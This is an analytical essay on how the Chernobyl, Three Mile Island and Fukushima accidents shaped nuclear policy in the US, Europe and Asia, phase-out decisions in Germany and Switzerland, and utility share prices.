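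This is good evidence that rivals of nuclear power made use of Chernobyl, but much weaker evidence that they stopped any reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions, because a central board made most of the decisions. In Congress, the study counts 37 bills as having high stakes for nuclear development, but only seven dealt with building, licensing or closing plants. Most of the others concerned international agreements and research budgets. Companies may also have given money to members who had already changed their minds.

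If the lobbying did work, it helped coal, oil and gas companies much as one company's failure helps its rivals, except that these companies were outside the nuclear field.

### American orders had already stopped

The draft has been influential beyond economics departments. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the draft, says that Chernobyl ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. The draft itself claims that the number of American reactors "fully stopped growing" after the accident.

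US government figures do not support the claim that Chernobyl stopped reactor building in the West. The totals below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, which counts a reactor as operable while it holds a full-power license, even during a long shutdown.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1974 | 246 | 16 | 55 |
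| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1985 | 0 | 62 | 96 |
| 1986–1990 | 0 | 6 | 112 |
| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 104 |

US reactor orders peaked at 42 in 1973, fell to 4 in 1975 and ended after 1978. The US fleet grew by 25 reactors in the five years before Chernobyl and by 16 in the five years after it, and peaked in 1990.

Reactors take so long to build that the fleet can keep growing for a decade after utilities stop ordering. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published soon after the Three Mile Island accident, reported that the average building time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. A reactor ordered in 1973 would have opened around 1985, and one ordered in 1978 around 1990. Growth would have tapered off in the late 1980s even without the Chernobyl accident.

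Makarin and colleagues do not answer this objection. They mention that American regulators take six to seven years to approve a plant and that construction can take decades, but they do not apply this to the break in 1986. Giving each country its own trend doesn't solve the problem, because those trends are linear and American orders collapsed within two years. They also treat the fleet's continued growth after 1979 as a sign that Three Mile Island mattered little, but the reactors that opened in the early 1980s were ordered long before that accident.

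*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the project, attributed the fall in new openings to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could reduce openings immediately because they affect plants that are nearly finished. But U.S. regulators issued 21 full-power licenses from 1986 through 1990, compared with 26 in the previous five years.

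One American plant, Shoreham in New York State, may have closed because of Chernobyl. It took 12 years and $4.2 billion to complete. It received its full-power license in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted.

The American figures also affect the result for democracies as a group. The US fleet grew by about 3.3 reactors a year until 1985 and by about 0.4 a year from then until 2003. Spread over 15 democracies, that fall alone lowers the average by about 0.2 reactors a year, more than a quarter of the simplest estimate. France may have slowed because it had nearly finished building. Csereklyei notes that by the mid-1980s reactors supplied 65 to 70 percent of French electricity, and operators sometimes ran them below capacity because there was too much power.

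### Why utilities stopped ordering

*Time* reported that the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and tighter regulation. American utilities also chose many different designs, each of which needed its own review, so builders gained little from repetition. Csereklyei reports that some projects cost ten times their original budgets.

Demand was weakening too. Csereklyei cites the energy analyst Charles Ebinger, who found that demand for large plants that run around the clock grew by 6 to 7 percent a year in the 1960s and fell off after the oil crisis of 1973. Utilities that had ordered reactors expecting the old growth rate no longer needed them all. By 1983, according to Power Magazine's *The Big Picture*, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors after spending about $10 billion on them.

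Interest rates are a less certain cause. Expensive borrowing should hurt nuclear plants more than gas plants, which are quicker to build. But inflation-adjusted rates began to climb only in 1979, after orders had ended. Csereklyei found no significant effect of interest rates or inflation on construction starts, although many countries lacked the data.

Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. The government's count is similar, at 53 of 124. It also shows that utilities cancelled about nine orders a year both from 1975 through 1978 and from 1979 through 1985, so the pace did not increase after the accident.

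Three Mile Island may still have prevented a recovery. Before Chernobyl, the new safety rules had already made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build, and some owners had abandoned reactors that were nearly ready. Lanouette, in *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*, wrote that the industry was in the news for high costs, court fights and cancellations. In a single year, utilities had given up on plants in Indiana, Ohio, Texas and Washington State.

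High costs and political opposition are hard to separate, because opponents can make a plant more expensive by delaying it. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that US states with stronger environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with some leading environmentalists' preference for coal over nuclear power at the time. Part of what looks like an economic cause may therefore be domestic politics that were at work long before Chernobyl.

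### The estimate of lives lost

In their draft, Makarin and colleagues estimate that 318 million years of life were lost because reactors were not built. Using satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020, they find that air pollution in the nearest city falls after a nuclear plant starts up, and from this they estimate that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They multiply the drop of 0.301 reactors a year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing plants. The United States accounts for 173 of those plants and 141 million of the lost years, and Britain for 33 million years.

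A later abstract, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), puts the global loss at 380 million years. The later analysis also includes news data from the Soviet Union and China, and it finds that democracies reported more on the disaster.

They warn in the draft that the figure "should not be interpreted literally." Their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl, and a plant may have replaced more or less coal in 1990 than it does now. They also can't put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller fleet may have avoided, but they calculate that democracies ended up relying on older reactors, which have more accidents.

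Another problem is that 389 is a count of reactors, while 816,000 years is the benefit of a whole plant, which often has several reactors. If the average plant had two, the global loss would be 159 million years.

The other problem is the assumption that Chernobyl is responsible for all the missing reactors. American utilities cancelled nine orders after 1985, and construction stopped indefinitely on three more reactors. Even if Chernobyl caused all of those decisions, they account for only 12 of the missing reactors. The other 161 would have had to come from new orders, and no American utility had placed one since 1978.

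Another paper, subtitled *how we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power*, attributes much the same loss to Three Mile Island. According to the paper, the accident halted the growth of the US fleet, and replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. Accepting both estimates would mean counting the same unbuilt American reactors twice.

### Construction starts instead of openings

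Construction starts lag behind decisions to build reactors, but by much less than openings do. Csereklyei counted starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, before Fukushima, and tested the effects of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 1969 accident at Lucens, Switzerland, which has the same severity rating as Three Mile Island.

She let each accident's effect last a different number of years in each country. For every country she ran 30,504 regressions, one for each combination of durations, and kept the one that fit best. Then she pooled the countries, adjusting for the previous year's energy use and construction starts.

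Lucens and Three Mile Island had no significant negative effect on reactor construction worldwide, but Chernobyl did. Its coefficient is −0.82 on a logarithmic scale, or −0.54 with a general downward trend included. Csereklyei takes the first figure to mean that countries would have started 82 percent more capacity without the accident. The exact conversion is 127 percent, but neither percentage deserves much weight, since countries started no new capacity in at least half of the years she studied.

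Choosing the best-fitting duration also makes an effect easier to find. For several countries the "Chernobyl" period runs to the end of the data, so it includes everything else that discouraged reactor building between 1986 and 2009. But the same method found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island, which makes the result for Chernobyl more credible.

The results for individual countries are more relevant to who bears the backlash. In the United States, Csereklyei found a large effect of Three Mile Island and none of Chernobyl. That fits the own-fault view if the country is treated as the actor that failed, although her estimate for Three Mile Island must include some of the earlier collapse in reactor orders. Chernobyl's negative effect lasted to the end of her data in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa. It wore off in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South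 Korea by 2005, and Japan showed no negative effect.

Csereklyei compared the length of each country's slowdown with the distance from its capital to Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, and found no relationship. Energy dependence explained the differences between countries better, since Japan and South Korea, which can't easily import power from their neighbors, went on building.

Chernobyl probably worsened an existing decline in reactor building in the West as a whole. Construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977. The accident probably kept them from recovering in several European countries, but in the United States there was little reactor building left for it to stop.

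### Italy and Sweden

Italy is the clearest case of a country leaving nuclear power because of a foreign accident. It held a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, and then shut down all four of its nuclear plants. Unlike in the United States, the decision followed the accident, and a slow decline in orders can't explain why a country would close existing plants.

Csereklyei's estimate of Chernobyl's effect in Italy is small and not significant because she measures construction starts and leaves out closures. Italy's four plants were also a tiny part of the 363 reactors operating worldwide in 1985, so their closure shows that a foreign accident can end a national program, but not that Chernobyl ended many. Italy has since joined France and Britain in announcing plans for new reactors, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*.

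After Three Mile Island, Sweden's Liberal government, with the support of the Social Democrats, called a referendum on nuclear power, which was held in 1980. Despite the phase-out that followed, the government let operators load fuel into new reactors and build more. About two-thirds of the plants were still running at the end of 2010, the year of the phase-out deadline.

Italy and Sweden each held a vote prompted by a nuclear accident elsewhere, in which they had no part. The Italian industry lost its plants, while the Swedish one kept most of its own for decades. The shared-blame view can explain why both countries held a vote, but not why their industries fared so differently, which depended on what each government did afterward.

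There is also evidence from Sweden that an accident can affect policy through voters, without help from lobbyists. Mehic found that areas with more Chernobyl fallout gave more votes to the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. In surveys, opposition to nuclear energy grew in those areas, mainly among people who followed local news closely. Fossil-fuel companies had no obvious reason to focus their lobbying on the places where rain had brought down the fallout.

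Finland's reaction was milder. Makarin and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Finns with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent after Chernobyl. Finland stopped building new plants but kept its existing ones open, and it resumed building in 2005.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet nuclear program eventually stopped expanding, as we would expect if backlash fell hardest on the country responsible, but the state kept running reactors of the type that had exploded. Engineers added material that absorbs neutrons, used more highly enriched fuel, sped up the emergency shutdown and set a minimum power level for continuous operation. Eleven of these RBMK reactors were still running as of Csereklyei (2013). The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

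Soviet nuclear expansion stopped in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made it easier to object in public. Csereklyei reports that Russia did not begin building another new plant until 2006 and that Ukraine had started none by 2013. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 and the collapse of its economy also contributed to the gap. Energy use in the former Eastern bloc peaked around 1990 and had fallen back to its 1970s level by 2010, so there was little need for new plants of any kind.

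Ukraine had the strongest reason to turn against nuclear power, and for a while it did. According to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, the protests of 1989 were large because opposing reactors had become a way of opposing Soviet rule. After independence the reactors belonged to Ukraine, which badly needed their electricity, and people struggling to buy food had little time for the antinuclear movement. By the accident's thirtieth anniversary, nuclear plants supplied more than half of the country's electricity.

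## Why Germany and Switzerland left nuclear power after Fukushima and others did not

Almost no fallout from Fukushima reached Europe, so contamination can't explain why Germany and Switzerland gave up nuclear power while Britain and France kept it. In Italy, which had no reactors left, voters blocked a plan to build new ones.

### The German decision

Germany had already decided once to leave nuclear power. The Social Democrats and the Greens formed a federal government in 1998, agreed on a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000 and made it law in 2002. According to *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013), the agreement allowed each plant 32 years of operation, and the last would have closed in the 2020s. By 2010 operators had closed only two plants, and only one of those because of the agreement.

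The Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, who took office in 2009, had supported nuclear power throughout. In the autumn of 2010 they extended the lifetimes of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14. That added 196 years of operation to the 67 that remained under the old law. In a poll for the environment ministry, 63 percent of Germans opposed longer lifetimes and 25 percent supported them.

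The accident in Japan came five months later. Merkel suspended the extension on March 14, 2011, and ordered the oldest plants off the grid the next day. On March 17 she told parliament that the government could not "simply proceed with business as usual," because something that scientists had thought impossible had happened in a highly developed country. She asked the Reactor Safety Commission to check the plants and appointed an ethics commission, whose members included bishops, professors and business leaders, to advise on whether Germany should use nuclear power at all.

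On March 27 the Christian Democrats lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a rich southwestern state they had governed for 58 years. They were still the largest party, with 39 percent of the vote, but the Greens had doubled their share to 24 percent and formed a government with the Social Democrats. Nuclear power wasn't the only issue. Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, points to a bitter local fight over Stuttgart 21, a project to rebuild the state capital's main railway station.

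The ethics commission reported on May 30 that Germany had less risky ways to produce electricity and should stop using nuclear power within a decade. On June 30, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 for a new phase-out law. The eight reactors already off the grid would stay closed, and the other nine would close in stages by the end of 2022.

### Conviction or votes

The most detailed study of how German politicians changed their position, *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation in a Contested Political Context* (Rinscheid, 2019), compares them with politicians in Japan and Canada. Rinscheid and three co-authors chose the three countries because they were similar in wealth, reliance on reactors and capacity to cope with disasters. Google searches about nuclear power also jumped in all three after the accident. The researchers coded 1,956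 statements about nuclear policy from 558 articles in one quality newspaper per country, and linked politicians, companies and campaigners who had made the same claims.

Before the accident, German politics had two well-connected camps, one for nuclear power and one against it. In Japan and Canada, almost everyone in the news supported nuclear power, and the few opponents had little influence. Afterward, the ten most prominent German supporters of extending reactor lifetimes all accepted that Fukushima had changed the situation. Merkel was the first to shift, and most of the change took three days.

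In Japan only one of the ten most prominent people, Prime Minister Naoto Kan, made the same shift. His economy minister argued for keeping nuclear power, and Kan resigned before he could put a phase-out in place. In Canada no central figure changed sides.

Rinscheid concludes that a leader can start a rush away from a policy only where a strong opposing camp already exists. Japan is good evidence for this, because Prime Minister Naoto Kan turned against nuclear power and still failed to end it. But only one country in the study had a strong opposing camp, and the German newspaper sample begins in September 2010, at the height of the fight over extending reactor lifetimes. The Canadian evidence is also thin, with 45 articles in four years.

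Politicians' statements in newspapers can't show whether they had changed their minds or were protecting their seats. Schneider, one of Rinscheid's co-authors on the comparison, later concluded that they were protecting their seats. One of the politicians who switched, Bavaria's environment minister Markus Söder, later changed his position on other issues several times, always before important elections. A study based on interviews with senior insiders found that the government wanted to remove nuclear power from the political agenda because it was the Greens' signature issue.

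Researchers who studied the debate in the German press rejected this explanation, arguing that one state election mattered too little to federal leaders. Merkel's memoirs, published in 2024, weaken their argument. She mentions the coming state elections and the human chain near Stuttgart, and describes a climate in which the government couldn't carry on as before.

The timing suggests that holding Baden-Württemberg was only part of the government's motive, since it passed the phase-out law three months after losing the state. Skea and colleagues report that Christian Democrats also had a longer-term fear that support for nuclear power would rule out any future coalition with the Greens. That fear would have outlasted the defeat, but so would a sincere change of mind, and the evidence can't distinguish between the two.

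Schneider's own survey doesn't settle the question either, because he and his colleagues collected the answers between August 2011 and October 2012, after parliament had passed the law. Of 48 organizations involved in climate and energy policy, 36 supported the new energy policy, and these held more than three-quarters of the influence that the organizations ascribed to one another. These results show how broad the consensus became, but not what produced it.

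### The Swiss decision

Switzerland had five reactors, which supplied about 40 percent of its electricity, and its companies had applied to build three more. In February 2011, voters in the canton of Bern narrowly endorsed a replacement for the Mühleberg plant in an advisory vote. On March 14, the day Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives, the Swiss energy minister, Doris Leuthard, halted the applications for all three new plants.

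On May 25 the Swiss government decided not to replace the country's reactors at the end of their lives. If each ran for 50 years, the last would close in 2034. Both chambers of parliament backed the decision later that year. Federal elections were due in October, and centrist parties that had favored building new plants now opposed it.

The Swiss decision sounds like the German one but required much less of the industry. It closed no working plant, and the 2034 phase-out date was only a projection, since operators could run a reactor for as long as the regulator considered it safe. The Green Party wanted a firm limit, so it collected signatures for a popular initiative, a proposed constitutional amendment that goes to a national vote. The amendment would have capped each reactor's life at 45 years, forcing three of the country's five reactors to close in 2017.

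Swiss voters rejected the initiative on November 27, 2016, by 54 to 46 percent. Rinscheid surveyed more than 1,000 of them repeatedly during the campaign, as support for the initiative faded. Their feelings about nuclear power and their estimates of its risks and benefits changed over those weeks.

Opponents of faster closure had warned that Switzerland would have to replace the lost nuclear power with imported electricity from coal plants. Many voters who had favored it withdrew their support at that prospect. Rinscheid attributes this to asymmetric dominance, in which adding a third, clearly worse option makes one of the original two look better. Someone who disliked nuclear power when comparing it with wind and solar power might accept it when comparing it with coal. He also found that the interests of established energy companies influenced how people voted.

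On May 21, 2017, 58 percent of Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new nuclear plants but set no closing date for existing ones. Voters had already shown the same preference in September 1990, four years after Chernobyl, when they approved a ten-year ban on new reactors and rejected a complete exit from nuclear power.

The Swiss votes only partly support the idea that Fukushima turned the country against nuclear power. The accident ended plans for new plants that had a fair chance of approval, since Bern's voters had just endorsed one. But five years later, a majority of Swiss voters still voted against closing reactors early.

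### Britain, France, China and Italy

Huhne, the British energy secretary, belonged to the Liberal Democrats, who had opposed nuclear power in the 2010 election. As junior partners in a coalition, they had agreed to let new reactors go ahead, and they stood by the agreement after Fukushima, which left no large party in Parliament to lead a campaign against the reactors.

Weightman's report gave the government a technical reason to continue with nuclear power. He argued that the earthquake and tsunami were far beyond anything Britain could expect and that Britain's nuclear regulator was independent of industry and government. In Japan, the ministry that promoted nuclear power had also regulated its safety. Greenpeace called his report a rushed job designed to approve new plants, but the criticism caused little public debate. In a poll that June, 36 percent of Britons supported building new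 nuclear plants and 28 percent opposed it.

Skea and colleagues add that British environmental groups were focusing their campaigns on coal and Arctic oil. The government had presented nuclear power as part of a package that included wind and other renewables, and it planned to build only beside existing plants, where local people were used to them.

The damage reached Britain through German companies. In March 2012, E.ON and RWE, which were facing the closure of their reactors in Germany, pulled out of a joint venture to build new ones in Britain. Hitachi of Japan bought the venture that October. Skea and colleagues judged Britain's prospects for new reactors to be credible but more fragile than before the accident. A poll of British voters would not have shown this damage, because it came from a decision in Berlin.

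France got about three-quarters of its electricity from 58 reactors, a larger share than in any other country. President Nicolas Sarkozy ruled out abandoning nuclear power, and the safety authority reviewed the plants and required expensive improvements. But in November 2011, five months before a presidential election, the Socialists and the Greens agreed to close 24 reactors by 2025. The Socialist candidate, François Hollande, promised less, including closing France's oldest plant.

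According to Valerie Arnhold, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, the French and German governments behaved more alike than the outcomes suggest. Both set aside the idea that experts could settle the matter by calculating risks and insisted that elected leaders were responsible for the decision.

China stopped approving new reactors on March 16, 2011, and ordered safety inspections. Work continued on the more than two dozen already under construction. The government resumed approvals in October 2012, under stricter standards and only on the coast. The pause lasted 19 months, much longer than Merkel's moratorium, but no party or movement could use it to demand an end to nuclear power.

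Italy was already preparing for a referendum on nuclear power when the accident happened. Silvio Berlusconi's government had passed a law to bring back nuclear power, which Italy had abandoned after a 1987 referendum. An opposition party gathered signatures for a vote to repeal the new law, and the Constitutional Court approved the question in January 2011. After Fukushima, the government suspended its plans and tried to repeal the law itself, which might have made the vote unnecessary, but judges let the vote go ahead.

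In Italy's referendum on June 12 and 13, 94 percent of those who voted chose repeal. Yasuo Takao, who has written on Japan's nuclear policy, reports that the result cancelled the law allowing new reactors. Turnout mattered more than the margin, because an Italian referendum counts only if more than half of all eligible voters take part. This one drew about 55 percent, the first to pass that mark since 1995. Fukushima probably helped raise turnout, although questions on the same ballot about water privatization and Berlusconi's protection from prosecution also drew voters.

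### Changes in public opinion

Polls from 2011 do not show that opinion moved most in the countries that left nuclear power, as would be expected if shared blame worked mainly through voters. The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 24 countries in May of that year, and NucNet's *Public Opinion Influenced By Fukushima-Daiichi, Says Global Survey* gives the share of nuclear power's opponents who said the accident had influenced them.

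| Country | Opponents who said Fukushima had decided their view (percent) |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 66 |
| Japan | 52 |
| China | 52 |
| India | 50 |
| Poland | 16 |
| Sweden | 10 |

South Korea, China and India all kept building reactors. But the figures cover only people who already opposed nuclear power when polled, so they also reflect how long each country had been debating it. Most Swedish opponents had presumably made up their minds long before Fukushima, around the time of the 1980 referendum and Chernobyl.

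A second poll, GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), found that opinion had changed a lot in some countries and little in others. The company interviewed 23,231 adults in 23 countries for the BBC between July and September 2011. Its chairman, Doug Miller, said the accident had made little difference in Britain and the United States. Across all 23 countries, 71 percent agreed that their country could almost entirely replace coal and nuclear energy within 20 years through efficiency and solar and wind power.

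Public support for nuclear power partly recovered after the initial shock of Fukushima. NS Energy reports a later Ipsos poll in which support had risen in 21 of 24 countries since the spring of 2011, reaching 66 percent in the United States and 59 percent in both Britain and China, while the French were evenly split. Support had fallen further only in Spain, Poland and Japan. A government that waited out the first year therefore faced a more supportive public than one that decided within weeks.

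*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance of nuclear energy* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) compares 42 countries to explain why opinion moved more in some than in others. Before the accident, people in countries with long experience of running reactors tended to view them more favorably. Afterward that experience counted against nuclear power. This would fit shared blame, since people who live among reactors have more reason to see themselves in Japan's position.

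The finding has not held up well. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, a later article, repeated the analysis with polls from 1996 to 2016 in at least 23 countries. It reports that national characteristics of this kind explained little about the shifts in opinion, apart from how much a country relied on nuclear power. It suggests that people's views of a new accident depend instead on memory, meaning how their society reacted to earlier accidents and how far it had accepted nuclear power over the long run.

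*Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) studied individuals through a long-running German household survey that conducted about 80 interviews a day before, during and after the accident. People interviewed in the weeks after the accident resembled those interviewed earlier, so the news probably caused any sudden difference in their answers. The share of Germans at least somewhat worried about the environment rose by 2 percentage points from 89 percent. More people described themselves as very averse to risk, but life satisfaction did not fall significantly.

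The Greens gained support across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain they gained only among people who lived close to a reactor. Worry in Germany subsided after the government announced the phase-out, especially among women, Green voters and people near the oldest plants. Goebel and colleagues credit the policy for part of the decline. The pattern across groups makes that plausible, but fear also fades without government action.

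The comparison with Switzerland and Britain is weaker than the German result. The British survey had no questions about the environment, and the Swiss survey included them only in waves about two years apart. The second of those waves came at least six months after the accident, so it would have missed a short-lived alarm.

### Comparing the explanations

The countries differed in several ways that researchers have proposed as causes.

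| Country | Nuclear share of electricity | Opposition before the accident | Next important vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27% | Mass movement, with Greens and Social Democrats behind it | State elections within weeks | Closure of all reactors by 2022 |
| Switzerland | About 40% | Repeated national votes since the 1970s | Federal election, October 2011 | No replacement of reactors |
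| Italy | None | Successful vote in 1987 | Referendum on the issue, June 2011 | No new reactors |
| Britain | 21% | Groups busy with other campaigns | No general election due until 2015 | Plans for new reactors kept |
| France | About 75% | Greens, with little support in other large parties | Presidential election, spring 2012 | Reactors kept |
| China | About 2% | No legal party opposed | None | Building resumed after a pause |

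Dependence on nuclear power explains little by itself about which countries left it. Switzerland left even though it relied on nuclear power more than Britain, which stayed. Among the countries that Skea and colleagues compared, Japan had the greatest need for reactors, since it got 30 percent of its electricity from them and imported over 80 percent of its energy. Britain had the least need, yet it was the only one firmly committed to building more. France got three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, which was probably too much to give up quickly, but no other country was that dependent.

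The danger of an accident does not explain Germany's exit either. Schneider points out that Germany scores low for natural disasters and, compared with other rich countries, for its exposure to reactors. The British reassurance about independent inspectors also applied in Germany, because Skea and colleagues rate German regulation as equally independent. On the own-fault view, people blame the specific faults that caused the accident, which would give Germans about as much reason as the British to keep their reactors running.

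The approaching election explains the speed of Germany's decision better than it explains why Germany chose to leave nuclear power. France also had an election coming, and its opposition promised only a partial retreat. Switzerland's government acted five months before an election and showed no sign of panic. The Dutch government had postponed its new plants just before an election in 1986. Each election pressed the government to respond soon, but the parties determined what response voters were offered.

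Having a substitute for nuclear power matters more. Renewable sources supplied 5 percent of Germany's electricity in 1990 and 25 percent in the first half of 2012. Closing eight reactors reduced the country's nuclear output by about 32 billion kilowatt-hours in 2011. Extra renewable power replaced 60 percent of this, and lower net exports covered the rest. Germany still sold more electricity abroad than it bought. Japan's grid had no links to neighboring countries, and its power companies had to buy more gas and coal while asking people to use less electricity.

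Surveys show the same change in what Germans expected. In 1991, 60 percent thought nuclear power would be a major source of energy 30 years later, though only 26 percent wanted it to be. By 2004, only 26 percent expected it and 19 percent wanted it. Skea and colleagues think this loss of perceived necessity probably did more than fear to end nuclear power in Germany, and the ethics commission made it the main argument in its report. The opposite happened in the Swiss vote of 2016, when support for an early exit fell once coal seemed to be the substitute.

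But Germany's substitute for nuclear power, renewable energy, was partly a product of domestic politics. The Social Democrats and the Greens had passed the law that subsidized it in the same years as their nuclear phase-out. The Greens had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement and helped to create the renewable energy industry, which by 2011 employed people and lobbied for itself. It is therefore hard to treat the movement and the substitute as competing causes.

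The best-supported explanation is that Germany and Switzerland had both an existing anti-nuclear movement and a large party ready to act on its demands. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) bases this explanation on news reports, polls, laws, parliamentary records and editorials from 12 established democracies in the two years after the accident. Bernardi and colleagues propose that a disaster is more likely to change policy when protest is intense, agrees with public opinion and has major political allies. They also propose that protest is more likely where campaigners can connect the disaster to an existing debate and use existing organizations. They offer these as hypotheses for others to test because they drew them from the same countries they were explaining.

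*Crisis, Policy Discourse, and Major Policy Change* (2015), Rinscheid's earlier article on Germany and Japan, similarly argues that the existing arrangement of officials, companies and campaigners around a policy decides how they respond to a crisis. A history of protest alone is a poor guide to that response. Sweden had an old anti-nuclear movement, but after Fukushima no governing party wanted to restore the phase-out that parliament had lifted the year before.

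This favors the home-politics view for phase-outs, though not for every consequence of the accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that safety requirements generally rose around the world after technical reviews of all operating plants, while national policies ranged from faster phase-outs to expansion. Operators lost their plants only where domestic politics was ready for a phase-out.

### Whether Germany would have left anyway

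The historian Frank Uekoetter (2012) describes Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power as the last step in a long farewell. Much evidence supports him. No company had started building a commercial reactor in Germany since the early 1980s, and a 2002 law forbade new ones. Even the government that extended the reactors' lives in 2010 left the ban in place and called nuclear power a bridge to renewable energy. In a survey in August 2010, 62 percent of Germans already favored a complete phase-out, and the figure rose to 71 percent on March 14, 2011, while the reactors in Japan were still out of control.

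All of Germany's reactors were therefore going to close under either law, and the dispute was about when. Under the 2010 extension, the last would probably have closed in the mid-2030s. The 2011 law brought that forward to 2022, about when it would have closed under the 2002 law.

Before the 2010 extension, Germany's 17 reactors had 67 years of operation left between them, and afterward they had 263. The 2011 law let nine of them keep running, one until the end of 2015, one until 2017, one until 2019, three until 2021 and three until 2022, for a total of about 85 years from the summer of 2011. The old law measured lifetimes in electricity produced instead of calendar time, so the figures don't correspond exactly. But the new law gave the industry about as much operating time as it had expected before 2010, and well over 150 years less than it had been promised a few months before the accident.

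How much of that loss Fukushima caused depends on how long the extension would have lasted without the accident. The Social Democrats and the Greens had promised to undo it, and several states they governed were challenging it in the Constitutional Court, arguing that the upper house of parliament should have had a vote. Both efforts might have failed. Merkel stayed in office after the next federal election, in 2013, and without the accident she might have kept the extension in place for years.

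Fukushima clearly changed the position of the Christian Democrats. Before March 2011, electricity companies could hope that a friendly government would extend the lives of their reactors, because one had just done so. Afterward, every major party supported the exit, and a company planning new investment in a German reactor could no longer hope that a later government would reverse it.

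## Who paid for the phase-outs and how long they lasted

German politicians decided to end nuclear power within four months of Fukushima, but it took ten more years to settle what the state owed the reactors' owners. Investors lost money on the first trading day after the disaster. People who lived downwind of coal plants suffered greater harm over the following decade. The Japanese company whose reactors had melted down paid for none of this.

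### Shareholders after Chernobyl

American utilities lost value after Chernobyl even though their reactors differed from the one that exploded. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, found that 99 of them had an average abnormal return of -2.1 percent over the first three trading days, and puts the industry's loss at more than $7 billion. Fields and Janjigian (1989), in *The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices*, found that shareholders' losses continued over the first 20 days.

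The losses depended on how much a company had invested in nuclear power. Some utilities in Aktar's sample belong to more than one group.

| US utilities in 1986 | Abnormal return after Chernobyl (percent) |
|---|---|
| No nuclear power | −0.2 |
| Less than 20 percent nuclear | −1.6 |
| 20 to 40 percent nuclear | −1.9 |
| More than 40 percent nuclear | −2.6 |
| Reactors under construction | −4.5 |
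| In difficulty with regulators over a reactor | −5.6 |

Investors seem to have worried more about American regulators than about another explosion. The companies that lost the most still needed permission to open a plant or to charge customers for it. The number of people living within ten miles of a company's reactors made no difference to its losses. Two of the hardest-hit companies, Eastern Utilities and United Illuminating, owned parts of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where a dispute over evacuation plans had already delayed the opening.

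Seabrook may also explain why Kalra, Henderson and Raines reported in 1993 that utilities with a little nuclear capacity had lost more than those with a lot. United Illuminating would count as lightly exposed because it got only 8 percent of its power from reactors, but it had a great deal of money in Seabrook, which was unfinished.

Three Mile Island is a better test of whether investors distinguish among innocent firms, because some utilities ran reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. According to a 1983 study that Aktar summarizes, the average utility lost 4 percent in the five weeks after the accident. Utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear plants lost 6.6 percent, and those with Babcock & Wilcox reactors lost 6.9 percent. Having the same make of reactor as the one that failed therefore added almost nothing to the loss from owning reactors. This is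 close to what the shared-blame view predicts if the group is the whole nuclear industry.

### Shareholders after Fukushima

In 2011 the losses spread to some countries but not others. In *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) tracked shares in four countries for the five trading days from Monday, March 14.

| Country | Nuclear utilities (percent) | Alternative energy firms (percent) |
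|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9 | +3.2 |
| Germany | −6.4 | +39.6 |
| France | −6.3 | +13.4 |
| United States | −3.2 | −0.5 |

Neither American figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The French row is based on one company of each kind, and the Japanese figure for alternative energy is also based on a single company.

Of the nine Japanese utilities in the sample, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, lost far more than the others. The other eight lost 3.0 percent on average, which, given the average for all nine, implies that TEPCO lost about 65 percent, some 20 times their percentage loss. The own-fault view describes that first week in Japan well.

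Over the next four weeks, the other Japanese utilities lost another 8.9 percent on average, though their results varied too much for this to be statistically significant. On April 13, investors learned that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and spread the loss beyond the company at fault by asking the other nuclear utilities for part of the compensation. Every nuclear utility in the sample except TEPCO fell significantly that day.

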